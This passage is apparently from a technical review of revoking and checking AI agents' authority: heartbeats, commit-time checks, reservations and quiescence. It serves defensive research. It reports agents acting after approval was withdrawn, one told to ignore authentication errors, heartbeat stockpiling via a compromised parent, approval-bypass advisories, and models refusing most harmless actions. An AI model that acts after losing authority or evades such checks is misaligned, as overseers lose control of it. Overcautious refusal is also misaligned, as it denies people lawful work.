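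The better argument for heartbeats is that they allow such short leases with little overhead. A thousand sub-agents with 40-second tokens would need at least 25 renewals a second from the authorization server, and all of them would stop soon after the server failed. With heartbeats, the parent signs one message every ten seconds for the whole group. An outage at the authorization server then has no immediate effect, but the sub-agents depend on their connection to the parent.

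When an OAuth introspection server is unreachable, the service querying it decides whether to fail open, although Deochake writes that introspection fails open in that case.

Like the exposure formula for tokens, this limit leaves out the time before anyone notices that something is wrong.

### Tests with running agents

Deochake tested the system with agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and did software tasks in an isolated environment. In the main comparison, five sub-agents kept calling tools after their parent was shut down. With ordinary OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The test's settings allowed calls to continue for up to 20 seconds.

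Another sub-agent received a malicious instruction to ignore all authentication errors and keep going. With only a guardrail, a filter inside the agent's own software, it made 20 successful calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, it kept trying, but all ten attempts failed. Deochake describes this as zero calls after revocation, but that count starts only when the last heartbeat expires. In the other test, the sub-agent made 48 calls before then.

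The largest test had 49 agents on four levels: 1 root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake shut down the root, all 48 others lost their authority within the 20-second limit. The slowest coordinator, worker and sub-worker took 16.0, 16.0 and 15.4 seconds, respectively.

These times are nearly equal, so the service probably checked a heartbeat for every level. If each agent had only stopped its own heartbeats when its parent's ran out, the delays would have added up from level to level. Deochake also notes that the number of signatures to verify grows with depth. But the printed algorithm checks only the direct parent's heartbeat. Under that algorithm, shutting down the root would stop the coordinators' own requests, while the workers could continue for as long as the coordinators sent heartbeats.

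In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost its authority after 8.16 seconds, just over the stated limit of 8 seconds. The extra 0.16 seconds may be only a measurement delay, but Deochake counts the test as a pass and says every configuration stayed within the limit.

Heartbeats added little delay. Five tasks took 19,700 milliseconds in total with heartbeats and 19,561 without, an overhead of 0.71%. A single call to the model took from 1.3 to 8.9 seconds, so a difference of 139 milliseconds could easily be chance. The added delay per tool call, about 6.5 milliseconds, is a more useful figure. A faster version of the software took 0.26 milliseconds to create a heartbeat, build a proof and check it. The speed measurements come from one workstation, and Deochake has not tested the system across several regions on real infrastructure.

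### Stolen keys and stockpiled heartbeats

Anyone who steals a sub-agent's key can pose as the sub-agent for as long as the parent keeps sending heartbeats. In Deochake's test, the thief and the real sub-agent both passed every check until the parent was shut down, and both lost access 13.2 seconds later.

Shutting down the parent stops all its sub-agents, so Deochake proposes a way to stop just one. The parent stops sending that sub-agent heartbeats, and the last one it received expires. However, all sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, which doesn't identify the recipient, so the excluded sub-agent could copy one from a sibling and pass every check. It might receive a copy automatically if sub-agents forward heartbeats to each other, which is one of the delivery methods Deochake supports. A parent could prevent this by including each sub-agent's name in the signed message. This would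 require a separate signature for each sub-agent, but at Deochake's measured speed, a thousand signatures take only about 50 milliseconds.

A stolen parent key is worse, because the thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely. The only remedy is to tell every service to stop trusting the key, and that message has to arrive over the network. Deochake acknowledges this and recommends that the parent keep its heartbeat key in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that can sign messages without revealing the key. The parent's identity key needs the same protection, since anyone who has it can compute the heartbeat key.

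An enclave stops a thief from copying the key but not necessarily from using it. An attacker who controls the parent's software could ask the enclave to sign heartbeats for future epochs. Signing a full day's supply of 8,640 would take less than a second. Sub-agents could then use these heartbeats as their epochs arrived, long after the operator had shut the parent down. The enclave should therefore sign only for the current epoch, according to a clock that the agent can't change. Having the operator run the signing program outside the agent is safer still, because a misbehaving parent then can't decide whether its own heartbeats continue.

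A heartbeat also shows only that the release agent is still running. The release manager may have withdrawn approval for version 8.2 in the meantime. Deochake suggests giving tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because they will end sooner if the heartbeats stop. But while the heartbeats continue, the permissions in such a token can stay out of date all day, so the publishing service still has to check that the approval stands.

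### Slow clocks and lost heartbeats

Like timestamps, heartbeats depend on the service's clock. In Deochake's tests, a clock that was 30 seconds behind lengthened the exposure window from 40 to 70 seconds. Deochake considers it better to depend on a clock than on a network, because clock error builds up slowly and can be measured. An ordinary uncorrected computer clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day.

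Lost heartbeats are harder to handle because they look the same to the service as a revocation. Deochake simulated 100 legitimate sub-agents over 100 epochs while the network randomly dropped some heartbeats. The table shows how often the service wrongly refused these sub-agents when 10% of heartbeats were lost.

| Setup | Longest exposure | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10-second freshness window | 20 seconds | 1.11% |
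| 30-second freshness window | 40 seconds | 0.15% |
| 30-second window, three heartbeats sent in advance | 70 seconds | 0.01% |
| 30-second window, two delivery paths | 40 seconds | 0.01% |

The 70-second figure is derived from the protocol, not measured. If the parent has already sent heartbeats for the next three epochs, its sub-agents can keep working for 30 seconds longer after the parent shuts down. Deochake says this buffer reduces false refusals without weakening safety, because the operator can still replace the heartbeat key. But the operator would have to send the new key to every service, and the protocol was meant to avoid such messages. A second delivery path achieves the same rate without lengthening the exposure window, so it is the better choice where the two paths are likely to fail separately.

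Deochake also allows a grace period, in which the service accepts heartbeats for a few extra epochs. Each extra epoch adds ten seconds to the exposure window.

The 0.15% rate of false refusals at 10% loss is higher than it should be. After the first few epochs, the service refuses a legitimate sub-agent only if four heartbeats in a row go missing, which has a 0.01% chance of happening at 10% loss. Some sub-agents probably lost their first heartbeat and had no heartbeat to present until the next one arrived. Counting those cases gives about 0.12% at 10% loss and 1.20% at 30%, close to the 0.15% and 1.24% that Deochake reports. If so, making sure that each sub-agent has a heartbeat before it starts work could prevent most of the false refusals at 10% loss.

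Forwarding heartbeats between sub-agents can also fail if some sub-agents aren't connected to the rest. When each sub-agent passed heartbeats on to three others, about 11% of sub-agents were in groups that no heartbeat reached, however reliable the network was. When each passed them on to five, every sub-agent was connected and none was wrongly refused, even when 10% of messages were lost.

The figures in the table assume that each heartbeat is lost independently of the others. In a real outage, the parent may lose its connection, and every heartbeat is then lost at once. All of its sub-agents stop within about 40 seconds, although nobody has revoked anything. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work.

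A service that has received no recent heartbeat should therefore record the trust state as unknown, even though it must refuse the request. If the network is working, the parent's special shutdown heartbeat can change that state to a confirmed refusal.

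## Checking authority at the moment an action takes effect

Suppose the release manager approves version 8.3 at 13:00. The release agent reads the approval at 13:02 and starts preparing its request. At 13:04 the manager withdraws the approval because a customer has reported a serious bug. The request reaches the publishing service at 13:05. The service confirms that the package, its destination and the release settings match the plan, but neither the agent nor the service checks the approval again, so the service publishes version 8.3.

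Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a rule for agents called commit-time authorization. Under this rule, a service may make a lasting change only if current evidence authorizes that exact change at the commit point, the last moment the service can still withhold it. An approval the agent read earlier is only a reason to make the request.

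### Approvals that did not cover what ran

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each case, the product did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy did not cover.

In five of the 17, something changed after the approval, but the approval remained valid. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes one such case in OpenClaw. After a user approved a command that ran a script, an attacker could rewrite the script before it ran. The approval still applied because the command's text hadn't changed. The fix ties the approval to a snapshot of the file. The first version of the fix missed scripts for two less common tools, and a complete fix followed two days later.

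Cursor had a similar fault, according to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). Once a user had accepted a harmless MCP server, an attacker with access to the shared code could replace its command with a malicious one without Cursor asking for approval again. NVD's *CVE-2026-35648 Detail* describes another fault in OpenClaw, which did not recheck queued actions against the current policy when delivering them. An action queued under loose rules could therefore still run after an administrator had tightened them. The fix checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the action to the machine that will run it. As Santos-Grueiro notes, the machine runs the action after this check, so a smaller gap remains.

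In the other 12 advisories, the approval had never covered what the product did, and nothing changed after it was given. Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments. OpenClaw treated approval to run a command on one machine as permission to run it on another. Checking again whether the approval was still in force would have caught none of these problems, because it was.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that such faults occur in real products but not how common they are. The fault also predates AI agents. Jenkins is a program that builds and releases software, and some of its scripts need approval before they run. Jenkins (2024) disclosed that, until a fix in November 2024, a user who could start builds could also rebuild or restart an earlier build whose script was no longer approved. Jenkins still blocked scripts that had never been approved.

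In the 2026 versions that Santos-Grueiro examined, the agent toolkits LangChain and OpenHands also run an approved call without rechecking the approval. In one set of tests, an owner changed the approval or the record while a LangChain agent waited to run its approved call. All 28 writes then went through without authority. A commit-time check blocked all 28.

### One complete justification

Commit-time authorization uses five kinds of evidence.

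| Evidence | What it must show | For version 8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval from the right authority is in force and names this exact effect | The manager's approval still stands |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Production still runs version 8.2, as it did when the manager approved the upgrade |
| Finished dependencies | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The required tests have finished |
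| Exact match | The request has the approved target, operation and content | The package's hash and destination match the approval |
| Permitted path | The route the request took is still open | Nobody has canceled this release job |

The operator writes a policy for each type of action. Every policy must require the live grant and the exact match, and the other three requirements apply where relevant. The 12 advisories without a change fail the exact match requirement, and the withdrawn approval for version 8.3 fails the live grant requirement.

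These facts often come from different services, so a program might collect one current fact of each kind and treat the set as complete. Santos-Grueiro shows how this can go wrong with two approvals to change a support ticket.

| | Is the approval live? | Ticket version it was given for | Is that version current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | 8 | Yes |

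Neither approval permits a change to the ticket now. But if a program checks separately for a live approval and for evidence about the current version, approval 3 satisfies the first check and the evidence that came with approval 4 satisfies the second. The program then changes version 8 of the ticket, which no live approval covers.

Both facts in this mixture are true at the same time. With the release freeze and the duty roster, the service combined facts that had never been true at the same time. A single snapshot of all the records would have prevented that error, but it wouldn't prevent this one.

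The remedy is to require one justification that supplies every kind of evidence. If *J* stands for a justification and *k* for a required kind of evidence, the two rules differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

- Safe: ∃*J* ∀*k*, there is a justification that supplies valid evidence of every kind.
- Unsafe: ∀*k* ∃*J*, for every kind there is some justification that supplies valid evidence.

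To enforce the safe rule, each service includes the identifier of one justification in the evidence it signs, and the check rejects any set with mixed identifiers. In a simple system, the approval can name the ticket version itself. Santos-Grueiro found this kind of pooling only in constructed test cases and in none of the 17 advisories, so this weakness is not known to have caused harm.

The rule doesn't require every justification to stay valid. If either of two managers may approve a release, and both approve version 8.3 before one withdraws, the other's approval is enough. A service that checked only the first approval it received would refuse the release if that approval was the one withdrawn, even though the release was still authorized.

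### Checking and writing in one step

The publishing service could check with the approval service again just before it publishes. This would meet strong stale safety, because the refresh comes after the request. But if the manager withdraws the approval 20 milliseconds after the approval service confirms it, while the publishing service is still preparing to write, version 8.3 will still be published. A faster check would shorten the gap between confirmation and publication but not eliminate it.

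The service has to make the check and the write indivisible, so that no change to the approval can come between them. If the same database holds the approvals and the releases, the service can lock the approval record, confirm the approval, publish the release and then unlock the record. A withdrawal then takes effect either before the check, in which case the check fails, or after the release is published. Alternatively, the service can use a conditional write, which the database carries out only if the approval is still in the expected state.

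The same problem arises when several agents share a limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit from different accounts. Each check uses the total of 9 and correctly allows one more, so both transfers go through and the team has spent 11. Locking the two accounts wouldn't help, because the conflict is over the shared total. Peng and Wu require the result to be one that could occur if the transfers ran one at a time, each authorized against the total just before it. Locking the whole system would achieve this but would make unrelated actions wait, so their design protects only the facts that the policy reads.

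Santos-Grueiro compared methods on three small services, testing each method with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized changes. With no check, all 12 unauthorized changes went through. Rechecking the target in a separate step just before the write still let nine through. Making the check and the write one indivisible step let none through. Every method completed all 12 authorized changes.

Shu (2026) ran a larger test of a similar design in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*. In that test, 4,403 of the 10,302 proposed actions lost their authority between approval and commit.

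| What the service compared at the commit point | Invalid actions let through | Valid actions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it checked only at approval | 100% | 100% |
| The action only | 60.5% | 100% |
| The authority only | 39.0% | 100% |
| Both, with the rest of the approved context | 0% | 100% |

The middle rows show why the exact match and the live grant are both necessary. The last row is weaker evidence of general safety, because all the simulated changes affected facts that Shu's check could compare.

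An agent that works through someone else's website usually can't make the site check and write in one step. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, found that the gap between checking and acting was widespread in ten popular open-source browser agents. Their defense watches the page for changes while the agent plans, then validates the page immediately before the agent acts. This lowers the risk but leaves a short gap. In an earlier test on 66 tasks, Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, combined three defenses on the agent's side and cut the rate of such vulnerabilities only from 12% to 8%. When an action has serious consequences, it is much better for the service that carries it out to do the check.

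### Reservations between two services

In the release example, the approval service and the publishing service are separate, so the publishing service can't lock a record in the approval service's database. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact action.

1. The approval service confirms that a complete justification exists. It then issues a reservation that names the action, the version of the resource, the policy version, an expiry time and a nonce.
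2. The publishing service opens a database transaction. Inside it, the service confirms that the reservation is genuine, unexpired and unused, and that it matches both the request and the current version of the resource.
3. In the same transaction, the service records the nonce as used and publishes the package. If any part fails, neither happens.

Santos-Grueiro tested this on a ticket system with a separate approval service. The five models prepared 300 requests in total, and the environment changed the approval while the ticket stayed the same.

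| Method | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Compare the ticket version during the write | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Read both services again, then write | Refused | Change goes through |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

The bottom right cell covers only a withdrawal that came after the first check but before the approval service issued the reservation. A later withdrawal has no effect until the reservation expires. In a separate test that counted time in ticks, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10, set to expire at tick 12, and the owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

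A reservation therefore has its own exposure window. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, a service can use it as late as τ + 2ε after it is issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, that is 1.02 seconds. The exposure is still far smaller than a token's, because a reservation permits one specific action once, however fast the agent works. An organization that can't accept even this delay needs a reservation it can revoke, or a commit that both services carry out together.

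A very short reservation may expire before an honest agent can use it. When 16 workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit, because the program took about 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it. With a separate process for each worker, this delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of requests for different targets finished in time. With a 300-millisecond limit, at least 99.69% did. An operator should measure this delay under load before choosing the limit.

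A longer limit doesn't help when many agents want to change the same record. If 16 workers hold reservations for version 7 of a ticket, the first write creates version 8 and makes the other 15 reservations useless. In these tests, one request in 16 succeeded, whatever the limit. Refusing the others was correct because they relied on a version that was no longer current, but each refused agent has to read the ticket again and ask for a new approval.

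Reservations can also hold part of a shared budget. In Peng and Wu's example, the first agent would reserve the last credit and the second would find none left. Zhou and Zhang point out that the service must check the remaining budget and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or two agents could both reserve the last credit.

If the connection fails just after the agent sends a request, the agent doesn't know whether the service acted on it, and a second reservation could lead to a second payment. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) keeps the original reservation in force while the outcome is unknown. The system may issue a replacement only after it has proof that the first request had no effect and has blocked that request from arriving late. All 210 trials with the payment company Stripe ended as the researchers had specified in advance. If a provider offers no way to establish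 the outcome or recognize a duplicate, the system keeps the reservation charged and doesn't allow automatic retries.

### When evidence is missing

If the approval service is down, the publishing service gets neither a live grant nor a reservation, so it can't complete any justification and publishes nothing. Santos-Grueiro calls this a missing-evidence abort and counts it as safe because the service stops before the commit point. This leaves no half-finished change to repair, and the agent can resend the request when the approval service recovers.

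The design returns a different result, a guarded abort, when the evidence is complete but fails a check. This only roughly matches the distinction between unknown and refused, because a guarded abort covers both an approval that the manager withdrew and one whose premises are merely out of date. Santos-Grueiro tested missing evidence by leaving out a required item, not by shutting down a service, so the tests do not cover a real outage.

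### How models respond when authority changes

An agent might stop by itself if it notices the withdrawal, and Santos-Grueiro tested how often five models do. Each model worked through 18 tasks with tools that changed records on local services. The prompt allowed record changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the environment withdrew the approval or changed another fact that the approval depended on. Each task had two such changes, which gave 36 runs per condition. Depending on the condition, the agent received no signal, received a notice along with the result of its preparation, or could call a status tool at any time. The services had no commit-time check in these runs.

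The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but unauthorized.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the model used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
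| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity requests blocked many of its runs. The remaining runs are not a random sample, so comparisons with the other models are uncertain.

The "no signal" column partly reflects the test's design. In 22 of the 36 runs, the environment withdrew the approval or closed the path, and the agent had no tool to detect this. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have shown the change, but GPT still completed 8 without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable's provider answered 11 of the 14, and Fable completed 6 of those without authority.

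Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but a notice has to arrive before the agent acts. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized runs with a notice, the model had sent the write together with the preparation step, so no notice could have reached it in time. The status tool helped much only when the model used it. GPT used it in nearly every run, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2, while Sonnet's fell only from 30 to 22. Even a model that always checks can miss a withdrawal that comes after its last check.

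An agent's memory can lead it to act on a revoked policy. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five agent memory systems that mark a revoked policy as invalid but keep it on file. None enforced the mark by default. The revoked policy ranked above its replacement in searches and led agents to take the unsafe action.

Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal when an agent acts after losing permission. Santos-Grueiro took three customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave every run full credit because it checks only the final state of the database.

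### Publishing code after a withdrawal

The test closest to the release agent's case used OpenHands. Each model fixed two historical bugs in a software library, tested the fixes and published them through a release service that Santos-Grueiro controlled. Under the release instructions, an agent that lost its approval for production should instead publish to staging, a separate test environment with its own approval.

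In one condition, the environment withdrew the production approval without notifying the agent, and the release service checked only that the code and target were unchanged. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of their runs. The code passed its tests every time, so a test report would not have revealed the problem. When the service also checked the approval as part of the write, it blocked production in all 12 runs. The agents then published to staging in 11 of those runs and stopped in the other. The same check allowed all 12 releases whose approval was still valid.

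None of these agents checked the approval's status before first trying to publish, so the service prevented the unauthorized releases. An agent that is refused may look for another route, and here the agents found a safe one because somebody had approved it separately and named it in the instructions. The test doesn't show what they would have done without that route. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they ran out of steps or made errors, so we can learn little about authority from their results.

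### The cost in delay and in lawful work

Compared with a purpose-written check that enforced the same rule and used the same reservations, Santos-Grueiro's software added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures therefore cover only the extra time from using a general tool, not the full time needed to check at the commit point. In one desktop run of the purpose-written version, issuing a reservation took about 26 milliseconds and using it took 29, which includes the write that the service would have made anyway. A delay of this size hardly matters for a software release or a payment.

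Wrongly stopped work is a larger problem, and it depends heavily on how the operator writes the policy. One test changed facts that had nothing to do with the pending action, such as another request's approval. All nine harmless actions went through when the policy tied each check to the facts relevant to its own action, but none did when it used one counter for the whole service, because any change then invalidated everything. In another test, each model sent two approved changes to the same ticket in one message. The service refused the second change because the first had created a new version of the ticket.

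Strict matching can also be too narrow for agents, which often find a slightly different way to do a task. In Tong and colleagues' tests, requiring every action to match an approved list exactly cut the completion rate for harmless tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points.

Leaving the decision to a model also has drawbacks. In a separate controlled study, Santos-Grueiro showed each model a prepared action and the result of a validity check, and the model could only commit or abort.

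| Model | Invalid actions committed | Harmless actions committed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |

GPT's result in the first column is nearly perfect, but it also aborted every harmless action, saying it needed to check again, which the study didn't allow. Sonnet and Gemma turned down more than half of the harmless actions. The models might do better if they could recheck, and the label for the first option, "safe_commit", may have made them more cautious. Still, a low rate of unauthorized actions means little without the rate of lawful actions the model completed.

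*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in models that review other agents' actions. On 1,215 requests with known correct answers, one reviewer wrongly approved a single request. Requiring a second reviewer to agree caught that error but blocked 171 lawful requests. In another test, which required a structured explanation with each decision, a small model failed to return a usable decision for 117 to 124 of 160 requests. The system blocked all of these, so a count of blocked attacks alone would have made the broken reviewer look strict. Software that compares records doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to use it when the only question is whether an approval is still valid.

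### What the guarantee leaves out

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to prove that every change a protected service makes has a complete and valid justification when the service makes it. The proof assumes several things that an operator has to ensure separately.

The services that sign evidence must be honest and accurate. An approval service that signs "live" for a withdrawn approval can authorize anything, and one that uses the same identifier for two justifications makes pooling possible again. Even an honest approval service will sign a wrong answer if it reads from an hour-old copy of its records and the approval has been withdrawn since.

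The policy must name every fact that matters. If it doesn't mention release freezes, version 8.3 can go out during a freeze with a justification that satisfies the policy. The check that let through no invalid actions in Shu's own test let through 25% of 2,560 attacks in a test suite written by others. Many of those attacks succeeded because they changed facts the check didn't compare, such as where a piece of data had come from. Shu's reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's approach let through 44.5%, although Santos-Grueiro objects that it used a different policy and a different kind of service.

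CONTINUITY, the system that suite was written for, stopped every attack. But when Santos-Grueiro ran it on other cases, it accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had moved to version 8. Each system handles the facts its designers thought to include. An operator should therefore list the facts that each type of approval depends on and change them one at a time to see whether the service refuses the action.

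Every route to the effect must pass through the authority check. If the company's old upload tool still has its own password for the production servers, the release agent can use that tool, and the request never reaches the publishing service. Tong and colleagues ask operators to list every credential and connection that can produce a protected effect. Their software checks that the system matches the list, but it can't find a route that someone forgot to include. The authority check also can't take back an effect that another service accepted before the revocation.

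Finally, the guarantee is only that unauthorized actions won't take effect, not that authorized ones will succeed. If the approval service fails after the manager has approved version 8.3, the publishing service refuses the release just as it would an unapproved one, even if the release contains an urgent security fix. A reservation issued before the failure still works until it expires, but longer reservations have the same trade-off as longer token lifetimes.

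## Work still in progress when authority is withdrawn or an outage ends

Checking authority in the same step as a write protects only the services that do it. Agents also start work that other machines finish later, and many of those machines never check whether the authority for that work is still valid. Revoking the agent's token does not stop work they have already accepted.

### A message that outlives its sender

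Suppose the release agent is preparing the launch of version 8.4, which needs 40 extra servers. At 14:00 it reserves them with a cloud provider, which holds them until 18:00 and charges nothing until somebody confirms. At 14:01 the agent queues an instruction for a purchasing worker, an agent on another machine, to confirm the reservation.

At 14:05 the manager calls off the launch. An operator asks the release agent to cancel its work and gets a success reply, then revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. At 14:20 the purchasing worker reaches the message and confirms the reservation with its own credential. The provider starts the servers and bills the company.

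*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case like this one. Everything the operator saw was accurate, but none of it concerned the message. The success reply showed that the agent's software had accepted a request to cancel, the revocation covered one token, and the exit ended one process. MCP and A2A (a protocol for communication between agents) define cancellation as a request, so remote work may continue after the reply.

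The queued message is a carrier, meaning anything that keeps authority alive after the original process stops. Agents create several kinds.

| Carrier | How it keeps authority alive | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated task | Another agent or company continues the work | Proof that the task and all its subtasks have ended |
| Derived token | It works separately from the token the agent used to obtain it | The issuer refuses every token that descends from the first, or the tokens lapse without a heartbeat |
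| Queued message or retry | A worker acts on it later | The worker or the service it calls rejects work from the old authority |
| Timer, scheduled job or webhook (a call that one service makes to another when an event occurs) | It creates new work after the agent has gone | The operator disables it and traces the work it has already created |
| Reservation or prepared payment | Someone can complete it without a new approval | The service that completes it checks the authority again |

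Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook because they produce more carriers. An operator who empties the queue on Monday may find that a scheduled job has put a new message there on Tuesday.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that a withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new. The root is the original grant from which the agent's tokens, tasks and messages derive their authority, which in the example is the company's grant for the launch of version 8.4. Root-scoped quiescence means that no protected service will accept another action under that grant, and that the operator has accounted for the actions that services accepted before they began to refuse. The procedure has four steps.

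1. The operator retires the grant in a central record. The record gives each grant a generation number, and once generation 4 is retired, nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The same step fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit.
2. Each service installs a barrier, a rule that refuses any action that relies on generation 4. The barrier has to apply at the commit point. The cloud provider may still accept a confirmation between the first step and its own barrier, but it must then issue a receipt that shows the order of events.
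3. The operator matches each message in transit with a record that the receiver accepted it, refused it or let it expire. Every message has its own identifier, because a simple count could come out right if one message was lost and another arrived twice.
4. Each service signs a report, and a separate program combines the reports into a verdict.

The provider's barrier would have stopped the purchasing worker at 14:20, but retiring the grant would not have, because the message was already in the queue.

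Without the third step, both services can report truthfully and still leave a message in transit undetected. One service may report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, while the other reports that it has received nothing just before that message arrives.

| Verdict | Evidence | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has a barrier and no open work, and every message has a matching record | The provider refused the confirmation, and nothing else remains |
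| Not quiescent | At least one carrier is still live | The message is still in the queue |
| Indeterminate | No carrier is known to be live, but some evidence is missing or contradictory | The provider does not answer |

A known live carrier settles the verdict even if other services have not reported.

### Why a timeout cannot count as success

Suppose the provider doesn't answer the operator for an hour. It may have no work left under the old grant, or it may hold a confirmation that it will process when its network recovers. The operator can't tell which by waiting longer, because it gets no answer in either case. Changing the status from "indeterminate" to "quiescent" after an hour would sometimes mean recording an agent as stopped just before its purchase went through. Zhu and Wang rule out this change after any timeout or number of failed retries. They also don't accept a majority vote,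 or the agent's own statement that it has stopped, in place of the missing evidence.

A deadline that the provider enforces limits what the provider will accept, whereas the operator's timer measures only how long the operator has waited. If the provider reliably cancels unconfirmed reservations at 18:00, nobody can confirm this one once 18:00 and an allowance for clock error have passed. The provider still has to report whether anyone confirmed it earlier.

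### Tests of late effects

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases, and all ended as they had specified in advance. In the main comparison, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both cases. It also went through when Zhu and Wang retired the grant but installed no barrier. When they did both, the service refused the action in both cases. The service also refused it after a restart, and when a second process that had opened the records before the withdrawal tried to act.

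The score of 17 therefore includes three cases in which the late action succeeded, as predicted. Two other cases left out evidence and correctly remained indeterminate.

A second program, which shared no code with the first, checked the records of all 17 cases and reached the same results. The researchers then altered records in 44 ways, for example by changing the order of events so that a message was sent after the withdrawal. They recalculated the hashes each time so that a simple integrity check would not detect the change. The second program rejected all 44 altered records. However, the same researchers wrote both programs and the expected results, so a mistake in their understanding could appear in all three. The tests also used local records instead of real purchases or messages, and contacted no outside service.

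Evidence from real machines supports the emphasis on effects. Liu and colleagues, who found that a revocation could be stored safely but never enforced, also compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete. The revocation was complete in only one of their eight scenarios. The rule that required only a stored revocation message wrongly declared it complete in the other seven. The rule that required a receipt from every gateway was wrong in five scenarios, and in three of those a gateway had allowed a call or an effect had occurred. The rule that also required evidence that no effect had occurred made no errors, but the researchers wrote both the rule and the scenarios. Under that rule, a late receipt doesn't erase a recorded violation.

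### Services that cannot be certified

Some services offer no reliable way to check what work is pending, no barrier, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can certify such a service from the outside, for the same reason that silence can't count as success. If the release agent had ordered the servers by email from a supplier with no online records, the verdict would stay indeterminate until someone contacted the supplier another way. This is a reason to check what evidence a service can provide before giving an agent access to it.

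The verdict also covers only the services on the list, and it doesn't undo anything. If the provider accepted the confirmation before its barrier was in place, the company has to cancel the servers as a separate action that needs its own authority.

### Agents that work for more than one team

Shutting down every agent that the release agent had used would save an operator from tracing carriers, but it can also stop work that somebody else has validly authorized. Suppose the support team also uses the purchasing worker, under its own delegation for the same kind of purchase. Withdrawing the release agent's delegation shouldn't stop the support team's orders.

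Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a precise rule for who should lose authority. VERA stands for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, and an edge is one delegation from one agent to another. Let *G* be the network of all delegations for a given permission, *e* the delegation to withdraw, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that at least one unbroken chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point. The agents that should lose authority are:

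reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents whose chains all ran through the withdrawn delegation. The purchasing worker and its sub-agents aren't among them, because the worker still has a chain through the support team. A tree cascade, which revokes the worker and everything below it, would stop them all.

A cascade can also revoke too little. If the purchasing worker delegates to an agent at another company, a cascade that covers only the first company's records will miss that agent, even when the agent no longer has authority.

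Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals from agent workflows they had built and run. The tree cascade chose the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and the cascade limited to one company did so in 49.0%. In 320 selected cases where a shared agent had another valid delegation, VERA preserved the agent every time and the tree cascade never did. Both scores follow from the definitions, so the frequency of sharing is more informative. Sharing occurred in 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input, but these were controlled examples, each repeated 20 times, so they don't show how common sharing is in real companies.

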